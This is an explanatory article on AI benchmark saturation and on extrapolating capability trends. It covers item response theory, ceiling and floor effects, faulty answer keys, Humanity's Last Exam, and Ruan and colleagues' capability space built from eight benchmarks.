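# Benchmark saturation and extrapolating AI capability trends beyond the frontier

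## What a benchmark score can and cannot say about ability

Benchmark saturation occurs when the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models score so close to the maximum on a test that the test no longer separates them. It is mostly a problem for people who follow AI progress over years, because their trend lines depend on measurements at the upper end, which a saturated test no longer provides.

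A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A typical one is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates answer 65% of them correctly, and skilled non-experts answer 34% correctly even with web access. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, passed both figures some time ago. Artificial Analysis reports scores of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, and the research organisation Epoch AI had already called it "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

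*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a course that many benchmarks follow. The best models start below 50%, scores climb and level off at around 90 to 95%, and researchers then blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. When the top scores are indistinguishable but low, it calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

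Their count is less certain than it looks. The index behind it compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical noise in their scores, so it detects closely bunched scores around 40% as readily as around 97%. It also treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index.

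### From a score to a position on a scale

A benchmark score records how one model did on one set of questions, and people infer the model's ability from it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every such inference rests on a theory of what ability is, usually an unstated one. The most common theory is the plain average, which treats all questions as equally informative. A model that solves an easy question and misses a hard one therefore gets the same score as a model that does the reverse.

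Item response theory (IRT) is the main alternative. It is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Educational testers developed it, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, to compare students who had sat different exams. The scale is latent: nobody observes it directly, and its users infer each position from the pattern of successes and failures. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply IRT to single questions, each with its own difficulty and its own "discrimination", the sharpness with which the chance of a right answer rises with ability. The same curve also works for a whole benchmark, with the expected score in place of the chance of a right answer:

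score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. When C equals D, the score is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units 88%, three units 95% and five units 99.3%. The curve is S-shaped, so each further unit of capability adds less to the score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chose this curve mainly for simplicity. They assumed that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, and the S-curve smooths the bends where the score levels off.

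The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when their difficulty varies widely. With equally hard tasks, models go from failing most to solving most within a short stretch of the scale. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty on its public scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which by convention puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

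The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. For example, doubling every C and D and halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. One number also cannot capture everything a model can do, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have built latent scales from tables of scores using principal components, which identify the main directions in which models differ, and linking, which connects benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. With either method, a strong model's estimated position can be no more reliable than the scores used to calculate it.

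### Why the information runs out near the top

Suppose a benchmark has n questions of equal difficulty and slope, and a model answers each one independently with probability p. Chance scatters its score around p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). To convert an error in score into an error in capability, divide by the steepness of the curve at that point, which for the logistic curve is a·p(1−p). The result is

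standard error of C ≈ 1 / (a·√(n·p(1−p)))

Statisticians reach the same formula through Fisher information, a measure of how far an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. For a single question Hofmann and colleagues give it as a²p(1−p), which is greatest where ability equals difficulty. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) sets out, is one divided by the square root of the sum. For 200 questions and a = 1 the numbers are these:

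| Expected score | Standard error of the score | Score gained per unit of capability | Standard error of C | Questions needed for an error of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 points | 25 points | 0.14 | 200 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 16 points | 0.18 | about 310 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.8 points | 0.32 | about 1,050 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 1.0 point | 0.71 | about 5,050 |

As a score approaches 100%, its noise shrinks, but the curve relating score to capability flattens faster, so the estimate of capability becomes less precise, which is called the ceiling effect. A perfect score gives no best estimate, because a higher capability C always makes a perfect score slightly more likely. A score of 200 out of 200 gives only a lower limit on C, about 4.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty at 95% confidence.

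GPQA Diamond closely matches the case in the table. The one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash amounts to two questions. At a = 1, this corresponds to an ability difference of 0.25 units, with a standard error of about 0.5. The true error is probably somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but a two-question gap is still weak evidence for ranking them.

This arithmetic is also a best case, since it counts only random sampling error. Real scores also vary because models have different strengths, and Jo and Wilson stress that models' errors shift systematically with the wording of a question or the settings of a run. Adding more questions of the same kind does not average out these shifts. *a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate the variation. It estimates that a score of 50% on the top tier of FrontierMath,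 a collection of very hard mathematics problems, would determine a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would determine it only to within 4.

That is a fivefold loss of precision, but the table shows a little over twofold. The fivefold figure comes from assuming that the scatter is equally large all along the curve, which, according to the post, fits badly in the tails. Epoch AI lets the scatter shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%, in proportion to √(p(1−p)), which reduces the loss to about 2.3 times. Precision falls under both assumptions, but how quickly is open to argument.

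Single questions show the same thing. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fitted an IRT model to the answers of 12 models, several of them from 2023, on 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. At the ability of the median model, 44% of the questions carried almost no information, and at the ability of the strongest model, 88% did. The 88% figure treats each question's estimated difficulty as exact. It drops to 6.5% when averaged over the uncertainty in difficulty, because a question that looks far too easy may be harder than estimated. But uncertainty also makes the models hard to rank, and the same analysis could separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with 95% confidence.

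Test-makers can trade precision for range. A benchmark of 1,000 equally difficult questions measures ability precisely, but only within a narrow range. A benchmark with more varied difficulty takes longer to saturate, but only a few of its questions are near any given model's level, so it measures each model less precisely.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty questions

The simple curve runs from 0% to 100%, and many benchmarks do not. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25%. Weak models then bunch around that figure, give or take three points on 200 questions, and this floor effect hides the differences among them just as a ceiling hides differences among strong ones. A fuller version of the curve has a floor c and a ceiling d:

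score = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Rescaling the scores before fitting can give much the same result. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the ECI sets the guessing level to zero, so 40% on a four-option test counts as 20%. Where the share of faulty questions is known, the ECI also sets the highest attainable score to one.

Benchmarks commonly contain faulty questions. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are defective because they have a wrong answer key, unclear wording, several right answers or none. In the virology section, 57% were defective, and removing them moved one version of Llama 3.1 from 16th place to joint first.

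On most of the 15 older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up, bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The remaining failures were genuine, so it is also a mistake to dismiss the last few percent as noise. For example, leading models of early 2025 still gave wrong answers when asked which object "got full of ink" after someone stirred coffee with a pen.

A few wrong answers in a benchmark's key barely change capability estimates in the middle of the curve, but they change them a lot near the top. If four answers in the key to the earlier 200-question test are wrong, with a = 1, a model that would have scored 50% scores 49%, and its estimated capability falls by 0.04 units. A model that gets 99% of sound questions right scores 97.0%, so anyone who trusts the key will place it 3.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 4.6. The estimate for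 a 95% model falls from 2.9 units to 2.6. The estimated gap between these two strong models therefore shrinks by nearly half, and no model, however capable, can appear more than 3.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

Correcting for faulty questions requires knowing the error rate to within a fraction of a percent. An observed score of 97.0% corresponds to 3.5 units if all the questions are sound and 4.6 if 2% are faulty. If 3% are faulty, it is a perfect score on the sound questions and sets no upper limit on ability.

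In practice, the ceiling on a benchmark's scores is not fixed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed. Those flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that its training data had included the relevant material.

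SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, is no better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If those tasks were all impossible to pass, scores could not exceed about 70%, but they rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete work passes. A single number d cannot describe a benchmark that is too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

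Even the hardest benchmarks contain errors. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI assumes an error rate of 43% for the old version of the easier tiers, so a raw score of 40% enters the ECI as 70%.

### What "beyond the frontier" can mean

People use the phrase for three different exercises, and each needs its own assumptions.

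The most modest extrapolation is to place a new model that is stronger than every model in the fit. The benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are already known, so the new model's capability, C, can be estimated from its scores. This works if the fitted curves also hold for the new model and if it still fails a fair share of tasks on at least one benchmark. The formula doesn't show when the second condition fails, because the capability scale has no maximum and the formula always returns a number. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only when at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

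Checking whether the old curves still hold is harder. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one with images, so a model's position depends partly on which tests it took. New kinds of model can also invalidate a calibration. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that judges of models' written solutions, calibrated on models from late 2024, underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

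To predict scores on a harder benchmark, a forecaster needs to know its difficulty and slope, but the only evidence for them may come from models that fail nearly everything. A model that scores 2% is 19 ECI points short of the 50% mark if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, and 49 points short if it has WeirdML's. The forecaster cannot tell from one low score which slope is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The forecaster must also assume that the harder tasks require more of the same ability as the easier ones.

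Predicting the capability of future models requires a rule for how C grows with time. The ECI fit does not include one, because Epoch AI uses only scores and assumes nothing about release dates or computing power. The forecaster has to plot C for successive frontier models, fit a line, and assume that whatever drove past gains will continue at the same pace. The newest models have the most influence on the end of that line, and they are also the most likely to score near a benchmark's ceiling. Even a correct forecast of C remains an abstract number until someone has a benchmark hard enough to convert it into a score.

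## Up to early 2024: fitting curves to single benchmarks and replacing them when full

Until about 2024, most people tracked language models on one benchmark at a time and switched to a harder one when scores neared the top. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks from 2018, needed replacing after little more than a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) noted in *SuperGLUE* that models had already overtaken non-expert humans on GLUE, and they built a harder collection in the same style. By early 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model led SuperGLUE with 90.3, against a human average of 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need a replacement too.

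MMLU, a 57-subject test, became the next common benchmark, and by January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on it. GPQA Diamond also became saturated, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* currently lists 14 legacy tests and nine that the index uses.

Each replacement broke the trend line. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 8% on its successor, the new test is harder, but one model is weak evidence of how much harder. To join the two lines, testers have to run the same models on both tests, and few models give informative scores on both. If both tests follow the S-curve with a slope of 1 and their difficulties are six units apart, even a model halfway between them scores 95% on the old test and 5% on the new one, where both curves are nearly flat.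 Testers also tend to stop running the old benchmark once scores approach its maximum, so the number of models run on both stops growing.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) tried to predict how larger versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, would do on existing benchmarks. The GPT-3 paper had reported scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden could not simply plot those scores against size, because OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which is an inefficient use of computing power.

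The forecast therefore started with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Researchers had already published scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size, data and computing power (compute). Finnveden used them to estimate the loss of a larger model, then converted that loss into a score with a curve fitted to the eight known models. To make the 11 task categories comparable, Finnveden rescaled the scores so that random guessing was zero and the maximum was one, then averaged the categories with equal weight.

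Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, and most looked close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. The straight lines would probably reach scores above 90% too early, since progress should slow near the top. The S-curves seemed a better median guess, though Finnveden suspected they flattened too soon and would underestimate the models.

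It is hard to tell which shape is right from scores in the middle of the range. For example, a straight line and an S-curve might both rise by 25 points per unit at a score of 50%. From there, the line reaches 73% after 0.9 units and the S-curve after 1.0, a difference that noise easily hides. But the line reaches 99% after 2.0 units, and the S-curve after 4.6.

Forecasts are even less reliable when all the models are below the steep part of the curve. Finnveden pointed out that it is rarely possible to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will be steepest until many points lie beyond that spot. For example, suppose three models score 2%, 4% and 8% on a 200-question benchmark, each with ten times the compute of the one before. An S-curve through the first and last scores reaches 50% at about 2,300 times the compute of the largest model. But those scores have standard errors of one to two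 percentage points. If the true scores of the first and last models were 1% and 10%, the curve would reach 50% at about 70 times the largest model's compute. If they were 3% and 6%, it would take about 40 million times.

GPT-3's own results included tasks of this kind. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, the smaller models made no progress, and then scores rose very quickly in larger ones. Finnveden left both tasks out of the straight-line forecasts and interpreted the jumps mainly as a sign that the tasks were narrow, so that a model that starts to learn the trick soon applies it throughout the task. The jumps did not show in the average over all categories, which rose smoothly.

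A third exception was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a description. Its makers built it in three rounds, each time training a model on all the earlier questions and asking workers to write new ones that fooled it. Even the largest GPT-3 model had barely begun to improve on ANLI, and Finnveden fitted no curve to it. Many other benchmarks of the time had also kept only questions that some language model had failed. Finnveden thought this was a good way to keep producing hard tests, but that it made the relation between any given year's tests and useful abilities less clear.

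Finnveden later compared the forecasts with newer models, including PaLM and GPT-4. The method needs benchmarks on which scores can still rise, however.

### What a flat curve predicts

Once the strongest models score 97% on a benchmark, a forecaster can predict 98.5% for every later, better model and never be wrong by more than 1.5 points. This is true whether progress in capability slows, continues at the same pace or speeds up, so the forecast's accuracy is not evidence of how fast capability is improving.

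Plotting errors instead of scores helps for a while. Near the top of an S-curve, each further unit of capability cuts the error rate by about the same factor, so steady progress makes a straight line when the error rate is on a logarithmic scale. Finnveden made a similar argument, but about the reducible error, which is what remains after subtracting the errors that no model can avoid. Without that subtraction, steady progress can look like a slowdown. Suppose four successive models make genuine errors on 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of questions, and faulty questions add two percentage points to each, giving observed error rates of 10%, 6%, 4% and 3%. The genuine errors halve every time, but the observed ones fall by 40%, then 33%, then 25%.

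Estimates of the share of unavoidable errors can be far off, though. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified implied a ceiling near 84%, but R&D World (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% in June.

A stricter scoring rule can also make differences between models visible again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. When success required consistent answers across repeated tries and closely related prompts, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of that wider spread is only arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 96% of the time has an 85% chance of four independent successes, while one that succeeds 98% of the time has a 92% chance. This arithmetic magnifies the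 noise as well as the gap. But repeated tries do add data, and they reveal unreliability that isn't visible in a single near-perfect score.

### Which benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks and looked for design choices that might delay it. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the leading models' scores divided by its standard error, so the index is close to one when the gap is small relative to the error. They counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or more, which means a gap below about 0.6 standard errors. The index exceeded 0.9 for 14 of the 29 saturated benchmarks.

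That threshold is generous. On a 198-question test with the leaders near 95%, it allows a gap of almost 5 points. The allowed gap would be 1.3 points if the formula used the full number of questions instead of √n.

| Property | Benchmarks | Relation to saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60 | 42.9% saturated among those up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five |
| Number of questions | 60 | Larger tests less saturated |
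| Hidden test questions | 4 private, 56 public | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Questions written from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English only | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Expert curation | Not stated separately | Less saturated at similar ages, though age may still explain part of it |

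Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed the properties together, but both results are weaker than they sound. The simple age trend is not statistically significant, and more than two in five benchmarks were already saturated within two years (the first figure in the table). Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's popularity, measured by citations, made no significant difference once they accounted for age.

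The effect of test size is partly built into the index. More questions mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a larger R and a lower index. Large tests can therefore separate models that a small test cannot, but adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't necessarily make the leaders take longer to reach the ceiling.

Four private benchmarks are also too few to show that keeping tests private doesn't help. Hidden questions guard against models that have seen the answers, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on private tests or held-out answers. But models that get better at the underlying task will saturate private tests too. Expert curation looks more promising, and several expert-made benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated for years.

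A low score for resistance to saturation also depends on the models being compared. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) gives GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only 0.09 for resistance to saturation but 0.39 for its power to discriminate between models. A test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate weaker ones, which makes it useful for reconstructing a long history of AI capabilities.

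### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a clear example of how quickly benchmarks are replaced. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025 as a successor to tests like MMLU, and meant it to be the last broad academic exam of its kind. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects, with a prize pool of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers tested each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 of these attempts left about 13,000 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final set.

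The best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were low partly by design, and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Some of the first rise in scores also reflects how the organisers filtered the questions. A model that can answer a question correctly half the time has an even chance of failing when the organisers screen the question, and an even chance of passing when they test it again. Choosing questions this way makes the models used for screening look weaker than they are, but doesn't affect later models in the same way.

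This effect is far too small to explain the scores that followed. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. That was probably a little early for models working without tools such as web search. R&D World's June 2026 table lists GPT-5.5 at 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 49.8% and Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

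The score rose from 8.0% to 74.2% in 22 months, but the two results come from different conditions because o1 had no tools. In the June table, tools added 5 to 11 points, so most of the gain would remain in a fair comparison. Without adjusting for tools, the gain equals 3.5 units of capability on an S-curve with a slope of 1. Another 3.5 units would add only 25 points, compared with 66 for the first 3.5, and bring the score to 99%.

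The set of questions behind HLE's trend line has also changed. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions. According to Scale Labs, the makers later removed questions that models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them from a reserve, which left 2,500. They have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in October 2026 and reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model it tested.

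That average combines two tests that are saturating at different speeds. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%. The reasoning questions may be near their ceiling even though the average still appears to leave plenty of room for improvement. The two leading models tied on reasoning, so their averages differ only because of their knowledge scores.

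Another way to refresh a benchmark is to delete its easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it still solves all the deleted questions, it would score 84% on the full 70. The lower score shows more room for improvement, but deleting the questions doesn't help distinguish the strongest models, since they all solved them every time. It may also discard information about older and weaker models that would have missed some of the 30, and a long trend line has to include those models.

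Changing the tests in an index can also change how far apart models appear. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, and 20 points higher on version 5. The top model's lead over the best open-weight model (one released for others to run) grew from 3 points to 12. Someone who plotted both versions as one line could mistake the change of tests for a sudden change in the models. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

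## 2024: a capability space built from eight benchmarks

By 2024, researchers could look up scores on the same benchmarks for dozens of open language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used such scores to build a capability space, which describes each model by a few numbers computed from its results on many benchmarks. The paper used those numbers to predict how stronger models would do on other tasks. The predictions were mostly good, but the models tested still had room to improve on the benchmark basis, the set of benchmarks that defined the space.

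Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's score from its training compute. They work best within a family of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most families have only three to five models, which is too few to locate an S-curve. Pooling families doesn't help by itself, because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues assumed that all families share the same underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. If so, one curve relating abilities to scores should fit every family.

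### From eight scores to three positions

They collected 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had training to follow instructions. The basis consisted of eight benchmarks:

- MMLU, the 57-subject test
- ARC-C, school science questions
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage
- Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to
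- XWinograd, a similar test in several languages
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions

The resulting table has 77 rows and eight columns, so each model is a point in an eight-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a method for describing these points more simply. It subtracts each benchmark's average, which centres the points on zero, and then finds the direction in which they are most spread out. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on, up to eight components. Each component is a list of eight weights whose squares add up to one, and a model's position along it is the weighted sum of its eight scores.

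If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, a few components describe most of the differences between models. Across these eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the models' scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first component gives some weight to every benchmark, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. They interpret the second as reasoning, because it emphasises mathematics and code, and the third as programming.

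These percentages depend on which models are in the table. The weakest, Pythia-70M, scored 27% on HellaSwag, and the best, Falcon-180B, scored 89%. With such a wide range of models, general capability will account for most of the variance, even if the strongest few differ mainly in other ways. The weights also depend on each benchmark's range of scores, because the analysis did not rescale the columns. HellaSwag scores span 62 points and TruthfulQA scores span 29, so HellaSwag has more influence on the directions.

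Kearns (2026) objects in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the first component is largely a proxy for model size. PCA also ignores measurement error, so it can mistake noise in the scores for differences in ability. An alternative model that separates size, ability and error was more accurate at predicting scores on unseen benchmarks.

### From positions to a new task

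The method rests on three assumptions. One is that a model's result on each basis benchmark is a weighted sum of its positions:

B_i ≈ γ_i · S

B_i is the result on benchmark i, S is the model's list of positions, and γ_i holds the benchmark's weights from PCA. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The same weights also convert results into positions, so researchers can place closed models such as GPT-4 without knowing how their developers trained them.

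Within a family f, positions should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

Each family has its own constants θ_f and ν_f, which describe its efficiency. For the first component, this line fitted well within families (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The last assumption concerns the target, the task whose scores the researchers want to predict. Its error rate E follows an S-curve in the positions:

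logit(E) ≈ β · S + α

The logit of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the S-curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The constants β and α come from models that have already taken the target task. For the actual fits, Ruan and colleagues used a slightly more general form:

E ≈ h · σ(β · S + α)

The factor h, which they kept between 0.8 and 1, caps the error rate on tasks where even a very weak model gets some answers right. It was 1 in most fits. The result is a logistic regression with three inputs. They fitted and plotted accuracy (one minus the error rate), so the signs of the constants flip.

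### How much room the tested models had

For the main test, Ruan and colleagues split the 77 models by training compute. They fitted the components and the curve to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then tested the predictions on the other 30. Two of the tasks they predicted were unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which other researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump suddenly in large models. With enough models plotted, the scores followed a smooth S-curve, and the components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. Predictions were less accurate for another task, transliterating words into phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

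Many of the 47 weaker models were already close to perfect on three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, which made the prediction trivial. So for arithmetic, the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its earlier value, which left a weaker set of training models. They also removed GSM8K from the basis, since it may include the same skills. The predictions still worked with these changes.

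Newer benchmarks had the opposite problem, because weaker models scored near the floor on most of them. Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict scores on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models' scores. They left out two benchmarks on which open models had barely begun to succeed, and a third, MMLU-Pro, because it was too easy to predict from the basis. For the remaining three, they had to include stronger models in the fit so that some training scores were clearly above the floor. The forecasts were reasonably accurate and better than forecasts from compute.

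They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas accurately predicted performance on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for GSM8K when models answered without writing out their reasoning, but still more accurate than predictions based on compute. Because the formulas were published first, they couldn't be adjusted to fit the new results, but the check covers only four months of progress.

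None of the original 77 models was at the ceiling of the basis. GPT-4, which the researchers used in a separate test of instruction-tuned models, was much closer:

| Basis benchmark | Best of the 77 base models | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 89% | 95% |
| Winogrande | 87% | 88% |
| MMLU | 79% | 86% |
| ARC-C | 69% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 59% |
| HumanEval | 55% | 87% |

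The separate test used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take many actions in a row. The fit left out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, but there were only three of them. When the researchers held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

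Even GPT-4 scored 13 or 14 points below the maximum on MMLU and HumanEval, and 41 points below it on TruthfulQA. The tests therefore support extrapolating from weaker to stronger models while scores on several of the eight benchmarks can still rise, but they don't cover models near the maximum on all eight.

### Five orders of magnitude

Ruan and colleagues point out that single benchmarks have a narrow useful range. HellaSwag and Winogrande saturate quickly for large models, while small models score no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. They argue that the first component is a smooth measure across at least five orders of magnitude. The training compute they list for the base models covers roughly that range, from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a factor of nearly 50,000.

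Four of their models show how a combination of benchmarks can cover a wider range than any one of them:

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 27% | 25% | 0% |
| Pythia-12B | 70% | 26% | 12% |
| Llama-2-70B | 87% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88% | 79% | 52% |

The two Pythia models differ by 43 points on HellaSwag, but both score at chance on MMLU. The two 70B models differ by less than a point on HellaSwag but by more than 22 on HumanEval. A weighted sum of the three benchmark scores rises from each model to the next.

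The wide range therefore comes from adding easy benchmarks that can distinguish weak models from one another. These benchmarks extend the scale downwards from the best models of early 2024, while the hardest benchmarks in the basis determine how far it extends above them. The easy benchmarks also keep their full weight after they saturate. A strong new model can then gain only on the other benchmarks, so the same improvement in ability moves it a shorter distance along the component.

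### The upper edge of the space

The equations also imply that the space has an upper limit, though Ruan and colleagues do not report this. A position is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, and no score can exceed 100%, so no position can exceed the weighted sum of perfect scores.

Suppose the basis has two benchmarks with weights 0.8 and 0.6, and a strong model scores 95% and 90%. Its position is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 1.30. A perfect model's position is 1.40, and no model can go further. Now suppose that weaker models have given a target task the curve

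logit(accuracy) = 6S − 8

The strong model's predicted accuracy is σ(−0.2), or 45%. At the edge of the space, the prediction is σ(0.4), or 60%. Under this formula, no model can score above 60% on the target, however capable it becomes.

Subtracting each benchmark's average first, as PCA does, shifts all positions by the same amount and leaves the gap of 0.10 unchanged. With more benchmarks, the distance from a model to a perfect set of scores is the sum of γ_i(1 − B_i), where B_i is now the model's accuracy on benchmark i. If some weights are negative, positions still have an upper limit, but a model would reach it by scoring 0% on the benchmarks with negative weights and 100% on the others.

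The edge also conflicts with the assumption that S is linear in log(C), because compute has no maximum and a straight line must eventually leave the space. If each tenfold increase in compute had been adding 0.10 to S in the strong model's family, the line would reach 1.40 after one more tenfold increase and give impossible scores after that. The actual trend would have to bend, which would look like a slowdown in capability.

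The published formulas show how much this matters for real targets. Entering perfect scores for every benchmark in the basis gives the following predictions:

| Target | Highest prediction for a model with perfect basis scores |
|---|---|
| Two-digit multiplication | over 99.9% |
| GSM8K, with written-out reasoning | 99% |
| Unscrambling words | 92% |
| Questions in Persian | 91% |
| GSM8K, without written-out reasoning | 74% |
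| AgentBench | 62% |
| AgentBoard | 59% |

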